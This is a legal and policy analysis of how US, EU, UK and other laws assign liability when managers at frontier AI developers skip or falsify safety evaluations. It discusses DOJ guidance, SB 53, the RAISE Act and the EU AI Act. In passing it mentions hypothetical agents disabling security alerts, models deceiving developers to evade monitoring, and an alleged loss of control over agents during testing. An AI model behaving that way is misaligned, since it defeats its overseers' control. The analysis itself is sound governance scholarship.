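Prosecutors have no fixed formula, but they mainly ask whether the program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith by giving it the resources and authority to work, and whether it works in practice. JD Supra's *DOJ Updates Its Corporate Compliance Programs Guidance* lists the more detailed subjects, including the commitment of both middle and senior management.

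Prosecutors ask whether managers accepted greater legal risks to win revenue, pushed employees to act unethically, or obstructed compliance staff. They also ask whether managers kept supporting compliance when it conflicted with a business goal. An AI company's written commitment to safety would be weak evidence that its managers supported compliance if its release managers had learned that they would be penalized more for missing a launch date than for missing a test.

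Prosecutors examine whether the company punishes misconduct consistently across ranks, keeps records of how often it does so, and disciplines supervisors who failed to supervise. They also ask whether it has withheld or recovered pay after misconduct. In March 2023 the Criminal Division began a three-year pilot program that let companies reduce their fines by recovering pay from wrongdoers.

In September 2024, the division added questions about how a company assesses and manages the risks of AI and other new technology, according to Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). NAVEX, a compliance software company, notes that prosecutors also consider the role of human decision-making and how a company enforces accountability for AI use and trains employees to use AI responsibly.

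These questions are mainly about AI as a business tool, so they also apply to a bank that uses a chatbot. At a frontier developer, they would be most relevant to AI agents working inside the company. If an agent with permission to change security settings turned off an alert and so helped conceal a crime, prosecutors would want to know which human had granted the permission and who was checking the agent's work. The 2024 additions would be much less useful for judging whether the developer tests its models adequately for catastrophic risks.

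Two other additions may matter more to an AI company. In a speech reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, a department official said prosecutors would consider whether a company applies the same technology to its compliance data as to its business. A developer whose engineers have thousands of agents writing code, while one compliance officer checks release records by hand, would do badly on that measure. Prosecutors also expect companies to learn from misconduct and problems elsewhere. By analogy, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that graders had seen models' reasoning by mistake, a careful competitor would have checked its own training runs.

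### Coming forward before prosecutors find out

On March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted its first department-wide enforcement policy for corporate crime. The policy covers all corporate criminal cases except antitrust and replaces the separate policies of the department's divisions and local US attorneys' offices, according to the department's *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*. It builds on a 2016 Criminal Division policy that the division revised in May 2025.

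Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully, and fixes the problem promptly and appropriately, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes a declination as effectively mandatory when a company meets these terms, whereas an earlier policy offered only a presumption of one. To fix the problem, a company must, among other things, analyze its root cause, discipline those responsible, and have an effective compliance program, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

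The aggravating circumstances include serious harm, misconduct that is egregious or widespread within the company, and similar earlier violations. Even then, prosecutors may decline to charge, but a developer can be least sure of leniency after the kind of disaster a safety framework is meant to prevent.

Enforcement policy seems to have softened on the involvement of senior executives. The Criminal Division's 2023 policy named involvement by executive management as an aggravating factor (Covington, *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies*, 2023). *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Musumeci and Finer, 2026) does not include this factor among the examples it gives from the 2026 policy. Prosecutors could still treat a chief executive's role as a sign that the misconduct was egregious. Under the sentencing guidelines, by contrast, a chief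 executive's involvement always adds points at a company of the developer's size.

Some companies come forward but narrowly miss the requirements or face aggravating circumstances that rule out a declination. According to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* (2026), these companies can expect an agreement not to prosecute that lasts less than three years, no outside monitor, and a 50 to 75 percent reduction in the penalty.

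Lawyers disagree about whether a company is protected if it first reports a violation to someone other than the Justice Department. Musumeci and Finer warn that telling only a regulator is not enough, while the National Law Review (2026) notes that the policy accepts some disclosures that went first to a regulator or a state. A developer that reports a safety incident to California may therefore not have protected itself from federal charges. If an employee raises the problem internally, the company has 120 days to disclose it, according to Baker Botts (2026).

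The policy protects companies but not individuals. The department says it wants companies to come forward so that prosecutors can pursue those responsible. Under the sentencing guidelines, too, a main test of full cooperation is whether the company has disclosed enough to identify the people responsible. In variant A, the developer would hand over the release manager's emails and might avoid charges that the manager could not. That outcome is reasonable if the manager deceived everyone.

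It is less reasonable in variant C, because the chief executive may influence whether the company reports the violation and what it tells prosecutors. A report that described the false record but left out the impossible deadline would protect the chief executive by putting the blame on the manager. The company could also lose its credit for full cooperation if prosecutors later found the messages about the deadline. The board should therefore have independent directors, with their own lawyers, run the investigation.

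### Four tests for an AI company

The general criteria suggest four tests a company could apply to itself, although no prosecutor has published a checklist for safety evaluations at frontier developers.

The rule on waiving evaluations should name the people who can approve an exception, and none of them should be responsible for the launch date. Prosecutors ask how a company trains people who can approve or certify something, and whether those people know when to consult someone more senior. The hypothetical developer fails this test because its release manager needed no second signature. A clear rule also makes it easier to show later that a waiver was unauthorized, which xAI could not easily do after the first Grok incident.

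**Does the company log every test waiver?** A useful entry records who approved the waiver, why, and what fault the skipped test might have caught. Someone outside the release team should then compare the log with records from the testing system that release managers cannot edit, because an empty log could mean either that nobody waives tests or that nobody records the waivers.

A company has a better reason to order such an audit under criminal law than under Delaware's oversight law, because it can avoid the presumption that its compliance program was ineffective if that program exposes a manager's fraud.

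Prosecutors assessing a compliance program ask for examples of deals that the company stopped or changed because its compliance staff objected. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a launch that the safety team delayed over the product team's objections. OpenAI's safety committee and on-call staff can stop work, but that power would count for more if the company could show when people had used it and what happened to their careers afterward.

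**Has the company disciplined anyone?** Under the guidelines, a company should discipline people both for committing a crime and for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect one, so it should consider the vice president in variant B as well as the release manager. A company that dismisses junior staff for unauthorized waivers and promotes executives who do the same would struggle to show that it enforces its rules consistently. But harsh punishment can encourage people to hide mistakes, so a sensible company would treat a manager who hides a waiver much more severely than one who reports it.

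### Where no crime is in view

A developer could pass all four tests and receive no credit, because this part of the law applies only where someone may have committed a crime. The guidelines define a compliance program as one that prevents and detects criminal conduct, and they cover only felonies and the most serious class of misdemeanors. If the release manager waives the second evaluation but doesn't lie to anyone outside the company, there is probably no federal offense to investigate or sentence to reduce.

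Civil cases are only a partial exception, which also mainly concerns dishonesty. PubKGroup notes that government lawyers could consider the same evaluation criteria in a civil investigation, such as one under the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for government money.

Criminal law thus gives the developer a stronger reason to keep honest records of its safety tests than to run the tests. If the manager had recorded the waiver accurately and told the customer about it before the sale, there would have been no fraud, even if the model had caused the same $40 million of damage.

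## What do frontier AI laws require, and whom do they hold responsible?

Frontier AI laws come closer than criminal law to requiring safety tests, although the American ones mostly do so by holding developers to promises they chose to publish. The European Union's rules for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws impose fines on the company, and none sets a penalty aimed at the manager who skips a test or the executive who allows it.

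### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

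The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it reviews risk assessments before deploying a model and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the process. But SB 53 does not prescribe any particular evaluation or require a developer to name who can waive one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) that companies choose their own rules and then have to follow them.

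They can also change the framework, but if a change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The hypothetical developer's board could therefore drop the second evaluation before a launch and tell the public a few weeks later. The release manager cannot amend the framework, so whether skipping the test is lawful can depend on who decided to skip it.

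When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow the framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

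Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or tampering with its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The invented developer probably would not have to report its $40 million of damage, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. It would not have to report the waiver either.

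In August, OpenAI proposed that California go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary.

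### How a waiver becomes the company's violation

Suppose SB 53 covers the invented developer and its model. To treat the release manager's waiver as the developer's violation, California's attorney general would have to establish four facts:

1. The second evaluation was part of how the developer managed catastrophic risk.
2. The published framework committed the developer to completing it before wider deployment.
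3. Nobody with the power to grant an exception had granted one.
4. The developer deployed the model anyway.

A developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the statute has no exception for disobedient employees. The attorney general would not have to prove that the model harmed anyone or that any senior person knew of the waiver. The manager's deceit in variant A might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, but the developer would still be liable.

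Whether the waiver breaches the developer's framework depends largely on how the framework is worded. If it commits the developer to complete both evaluations, the waiver breaks that commitment whoever made the decision. If it promises only a process for completing them, the developer could argue that it had such a process and one employee evaded it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It also found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, which makes those commitments hard for a manager to break.

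The false release record in variant A could lead to another violation. If the developer's transparency report repeats that both evaluations took place, the developer has published a false statement about its compliance. The developer would rely on the good-faith exception, and the people who wrote the report may have believed the statement. SB 53 does not specify whose good faith counts, so a court would face much the same question as in the Bank of New England case, where knowledge was split among employees. The exception also requires the statement to have been reasonable, and the attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a record that one manager with a launch deadline could certify alone. In variant B, the vice president's knowledge would further weaken the developer's case.

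If the two-evaluation rule appears only in an internal policy, the argument usually fails at the second step. The developer's duty is to comply with its framework, which SB 53 defines as "documented" protocols and requires it to publish. A spoken order from the chief executive is not part of the framework, and an unpublished release checklist probably isn't either.

An internal order can still matter. The published framework might promise that staff will follow the company's release procedures, which would incorporate the checklist by reference. A developer may also redact parts of its framework to protect trade secrets or security, but the statute does not excuse it from following those parts. And if the developer tells the public that it tests every model twice, the waiver can make that statement misleading even though the rule was never public.

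### Who pays in California

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations, but an attorney general could plausibly treat the skipped evaluation and the false transparency report as two. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so none of the people in the invented case can be liable for it.

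Other California laws may apply to individual managers and executives. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful business practices, so the attorney general can base a claim on a breach of another statute. Any person who violates the law faces civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and California courts have applied it to executives who personally took part in the unlawful practice. An executive who knowingly approved a false transparency report would be at more risk than a manager who only skipped a safety test.

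The damaged business has no claim under SB 53, but the statute leaves its other remedies intact. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and caused the type of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The business could try to use that presumption against the developer. The developer would argue that a $40 million loss is not the kind of catastrophe SB 53 is meant to prevent.

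### The allegations against OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels and safeguards. The Midas Project alleged that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests had not shown that ability, and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

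OpenAI may have always intended this interpretation, but the company explained it in the safety report it released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. If a developer can decide what an unclear promise means on the day it releases a model, the duty to publish and justify changes will not restrain it much.

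There is no sign that a manager overrode OpenAI's leaders in this dispute, and OpenAI defended the release as a company. If a manager had adopted the narrow reading on their own and the company had later rejected it, OpenAI would have had more trouble calling the wording ambiguous.

In September, the Midas Project made the broader allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to meet the law's requirements. Under it, OpenAI is to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

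OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. That is only a partial answer, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish summaries of the assessments described in the newer document if it carried them out. If it didn't carry them out, it seems to have broken its own framework. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did the assessments or who made the decision.

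It is also unclear which promises in the two documents are legally binding. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI pledges to halt development of a model that reaches "critical" risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, several experts told Nolan (2026) that the models involved appeared to have reached that level. Nolan described the framework as voluntary, but in February the Midas Project had treated it as binding under SB 53. If only the newer document is binding, an OpenAI manager who ignored the pledge to halt might not put the company in breach of SB 53.

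In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. By early December, it does not appear to have taken any public action on either Midas Project allegation. However, it announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on November 16.

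The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its experiments and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaches of unpublished rules can therefore matter in court, since the state uses them as evidence that the company's public assurances were false. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

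California's lawsuit against OpenAI blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, not a disobedient employee. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed parties. Unlike the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, California did not name Sam Altman. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports it has produced since the hack.

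### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53, and the same duty to comply with a published framework. Waiving a published commitment would therefore put the developer in violation, much as it would in California. New York requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", which may leave less room for vague promises.

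A developer in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A middle manager's knowledge may be enough to start that period, because ordinary agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs. A manager who conceals an incident could therefore make the developer miss the deadline before its leaders hear about the incident.

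New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act gives injured people no right to sue. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A developer might use this provision to blame a disobedient manager, but doing so probably would not help much, because the penalty for failing to follow a framework does not depend on harm. In a suit for damages, the developer would still be vicariously liable for its employee.

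Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that names three contacts for official inquiries. The contacts must receive the inquiries, but the act does not make them answerable for safety. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can impose penalties of $1,000 a day for missing or false statements. That provision refers to "any person", which includes individuals, but the developer would most likely be the one penalized because it has the duty to file.

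### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties regardless of what a company has promised. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm) if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the invented developer offers its model in Europe and needed the second evaluation to meet these duties, the waiver could violate the act even if the two-evaluation rule was an unpublished internal order.

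The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI's annualized revenue has passed $40 billion, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The maximum fine on $40 billion in turnover would be $1.2 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market.

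A manager's disobedience of leadership is unlikely to protect the provider. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator can fine a company for an intentional or negligent violation by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if management knew nothing about it. The AI Act uses the same standards of fault, so the Commission would probably ask the court to apply the same rule.

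| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Maximum fine on the company | Could waiving an unpublished safety order break it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Usually not |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if the act required the test |

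Models that were already on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers can show that they meet the AI Act's duties by following its Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to report serious incidents, including serious harm to property. The invented developer might therefore have to report in Europe the $40 million of damage that it could probably keep from California's regulators.

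### Who decides inside the company

The Code's eighth safety commitment comes closest to dealing with overrides directly. Signatories must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company and give those people adequate resources. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
| --- | --- |
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
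| Managing the risk | Executives who run research or products, who pass parts of the job to operational managers |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | An internal or external auditor |

In this arrangement, the release manager could be one of the operational managers assigned a share of the risk. An unauthorized waiver would then be much easier to identify, and the separate risk executive would have a reason to look for one. But the Code assigns responsibility only within the company, so a manager who neglects an assigned risk answers to the employer, and the Commission fines the provider.

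Companies' own frameworks were far from this standard in December 2025. That month, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 20 percent for risk governance and zero for having an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75 percent on the executive criterion, Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25 percent, and most of the others scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit.

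The researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. When a framework doesn't state who has that authority, an outsider can't easily tell whether a manager overrode a directive or made an authorized exception. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may have stronger controls than it publishes. Some frameworks have changed since. Still, a framework combining the best practice from each company would have scored 75 percent on governance, so technical difficulty doesn't explain most of the gap.

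OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was clearer than most about who makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy a model, and the board's safety committee can review that decision. A release manager who has not been designated has no authority to accept the risk of a missed evaluation. But if the chief executive delegates informally, the manager may later be able to claim that authority.

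Responsibility below that level is less settled. TNW repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in late July 2026 and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Risk staff who work close to the engineers may notice problems sooner, but this arrangement can also make the same team responsible for both launching a model and objecting to the launch. The Code's separate risk executive is meant to prevent that overlap.

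An outside auditor could find a waiver that a developer's own staff had missed or hidden, but California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties. In September 2026 the state enacted two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).

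### Federal investigations and proposals

No federal law requires frontier developers to follow a safety framework, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Testifying does not by itself make an executive liable.

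The commission can, however, pursue individuals who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. After hackers stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the commission issued a 2023 order that bound both the company and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas. Rellas must set up a security program at certain future companies he leads. The commission had alleged, among other failures, that he never hired a senior executive for data security. To bring a similar case against an AI executive, the commission would need evidence that the company broke public promises about safety and that the executive personally played a part in them.

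Proposals in Congress mostly focus on companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing program and fine those that refuse at least $1 million a day. A bill that Anthropic circulated privately would let the government block a model if the government convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The leaked draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. Federal law overrides SB 53 where the two conflict, so a broad federal statute could remove the duty to follow a published framework unless Congress included a similar duty.

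Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Companies would bear these duties, and the outline does not appear to include penalties for individuals.

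Such a law could still expose individuals to prosecution. If a developer had to submit its risk assessments to a federal agency, a false record like the release manager's would reach the agency, and prosecutors could charge the manager with making a false statement.

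## How do other legal systems and regulated industries assign responsibility?

Frontier AI laws fine the company and mostly leave it to discipline its own managers, but other systems divide responsibility differently. For decades, British criminal law let a large company escape conviction by showing that a manager had failed to follow its system. British banking rules now assign specific duties to individual executives. Aviation regulators and American securities law also require companies to name who is responsible, and legislators have tried to copy parts of these arrangements for AI.

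### The shop manager who was not the company

In September 1969, a Tesco supermarket in Northwich, England, advertised washing powder on a poster at 2 shillings and 11 pence but charged a pensioner a shilling more. The discounted packs had sold out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price packs the evening before without telling the store manager, John Clement. The next morning, Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in his checking book without looking at the shelf. Magistrates convicted Tesco of misleading customers about the price and fined it £25.

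The offense under the Trade Descriptions Act required no guilty intent, but the Act gave a defense to anyone who could blame another person and had personally taken all reasonable precautions. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted Tesco's defense. Tesco had trained its store manager, Clement, sent him written instructions, and put a branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director between him and the board. Lord Reid reasoned that only the people who direct a company act as the company, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Their subordinates carry out orders, even if they have some discretion, so Clement's failure did not count as Tesco's.

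To avoid liability, Tesco only had to show that its system was good and that the man who failed to follow it was junior enough. The American federal rule is nearly the opposite. In *Hilton Hotels*, the hotel company was guilty even though its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions.

The rule favored large companies. A company whose owner runs its only shop is responsible for the owner's mistakes, but a chain with several hundred stores can blame its managers. The prosecution had warned the court that "the more remote the owner, the less likely is he to be convicted". Six weeks after the decision, according to Hansard (1971), the parliamentary record, a member of Parliament complained that nobody had expected the act to let a large firm escape liability by blaming one of its managers. The minister saw no need to change the law.

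A later case is even closer to the invented one. St Regis, a paper manufacturer, had to record how much solid waste one of its mills released into a river. The mill's technical manager, Mr. Steer, falsified the records, and a jury convicted both him and the company of intentionally making false entries. The Court of Appeal held in *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011) that Steer's intention could not count as the company's. He worked at the smallest of five mills, several ranks below the divisional directors, and company policy gave him no discretion to falsify anything. St Regis had, however, pleaded guilty to 14 offenses of breaching its permit, which required no intent. Under the same approach, the release manager who marked a skipped evaluation as complete in variant A would have committed the crime alone.

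### From the "directing mind" to the senior manager

British judges did not always apply Lord Reid's test. In 1994, the House of Lords held that concrete suppliers were in contempt of court because local employees had fixed prices, even though the companies had expressly forbidden it. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a chief investment officer and a portfolio manager had bought a large stake in a listed New Zealand company without their board's knowledge. New Zealand law required their employer to disclose the stake, but it did not. The Privy Council, the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals, treated the investment officer's knowledge as the company's.

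Lord Hoffmann reasoned that judges should ask whose knowledge a statute was meant to cover. If only the board's knowledge counted, companies could avoid the disclosure rule by having boards that paid little attention to their investment managers. But his approach made the answer depend on each statute's wording and purpose, and in the St Regis case the Court of Appeal saw no reason to depart from the Tesco rule.

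Even very senior people could fall outside that rule. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, cites a 2018 case against Barclays in which the High Court required a "directing mind" to have full discretion to act independently of the board on the matter in question. A chief executive who needs the board's approval for a transaction may not qualify. Oddly, in variant C, the more fully the board had reserved safety decisions for itself, the harder it would be to attribute to the company a crime the chief executive committed by ignoring the board.

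By 2022 the Law Commission, which advised the government on reform through its *Corporate criminal liability* project, had acknowledged that small companies could be much easier to hold to account than large ones. The commission did not recommend the American rule. Parliament adopted a version of one of the commission's other options, under which a company commits the offense if a senior manager does. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 introduced this test for fraud, bribery and other economic crimes. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced it with a test that covers every criminal offense and has been in force since June 29, 2026.

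A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organizing all or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how to do so. The manager must have acted within their actual or apparent authority, but nobody has to have authorized the crime itself. According to the official notes quoted in McDermott Will & Schulte's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026), it is enough that the act was "of a type" the manager was authorized to undertake. Certifying test results is the release manager's job, so falsely certifying them would probably meet this condition.

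### Would the release manager count?

If the release manager sent the false record to a British customer to sell the developer's model, that could be fraud under British law. The act covers foreign companies when the case has a sufficient connection to Britain, and a sale that caused a loss there would probably qualify.

Whether the developer is guilty too would depend on what the manager actually controls, not on title or pay. The official notes relate a "substantial part" of the business to that part's importance. At a company that earns most of its money from a few models, deciding when they are ready to launch is plainly important. A release manager who makes that decision for every major model could well be a senior manager. One of a dozen release managers, each applying the board's checklist to a different product, probably would not be, though the vice president above them might be.

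Clifford Chance's *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (2026) gives examples that support this distinction. The firm thinks a head of operations who has staff falsify pollution records could be a senior manager, depending on the company's size and structure. It considers factory managers likely to qualify, but managers of individual pubs, restaurants and hotels unlikely to. As a store manager, Clement would therefore probably still not have his acts attributed to Tesco.

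A second British offense makes organizations liable for fraud by more junior people. Since September 2025, a large organization has been guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or someone else working for it commits fraud to benefit the organization or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud.

| Rule | Whose crime counts? | Must the person intend to benefit the company? | Can a good compliance program acquit the company? |
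| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal law | Any employee acting within the scope of the job | Yes, at least in part | No |
| British senior manager test | A senior manager acting within actual or apparent authority | No | No |
| British failure to prevent fraud | Anyone performing services for a large organization | Yes, or to benefit its clients | Yes, if its procedures were reasonable |

Britain's rule on fraud by senior managers has thus gone from more lenient than America's to harsher in some ways. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that a company could be guilty even of a fraud in which a senior manager stole from it. In practice, much will depend on prosecutors. The law firm expects them to consider whether the manager hid the crime and whether company policy clearly prohibited it, both of which would help the developer in variant A. In May 2026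 the firm reported that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the test. For most of the newly covered offenses, prosecutors cannot offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends charges while a company meets agreed terms, so they must either prosecute or drop the case.

Canada moved in this direction earlier, and its test can reach as far down as a site supervisor. On Christmas Eve 2009, a suspended platform collapsed at a Toronto apartment building and killed four workers, most of whom had no safety line. The contractor, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence because its site supervisor counted as a "senior officer", and an appeals court raised its fine to 750,000 Canadian dollars. A project manager who knew there were too few safety lines and let the work continue was sentenced to three and a half years in prison.

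Australia's federal criminal code allows prosecutors to prove a company's fault by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the violation. This approach would suit a case where managers had waived the same legally required test at launch after launch. Prosecutors have seldom used it, partly because culture is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

The rule in British civil suits is much closer to America's. Petrin explains that a British company can be vicariously liable for wrongs by people lower in its hierarchy. The damaged business would therefore not have to show that the release manager was senior.

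### Named responsibilities in British banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that bank executives had escaped blame by saying they did not know what happened below them, or that a committee had decided. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most of the financial industry by the end of 2019.

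A UK bank needs a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalize the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

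The bank itself must certify every year that staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs if those jobs could cause significant harm. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care, apply to nearly everyone except support staff. At an AI developer organized this way, the head of testing would hold a named responsibility, and the release manager would need an annual certificate that the company could refuse to renew after an unauthorized waiver.

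According to the official notes to the 2013 act, non-executive directors, and sometimes directors of a parent company, also count as senior managers if they take part in decisions about the business. Under a similar rule for AI, a member of OpenAI's safety committee could hold a named responsibility even though the committee is outside the company that releases the models.

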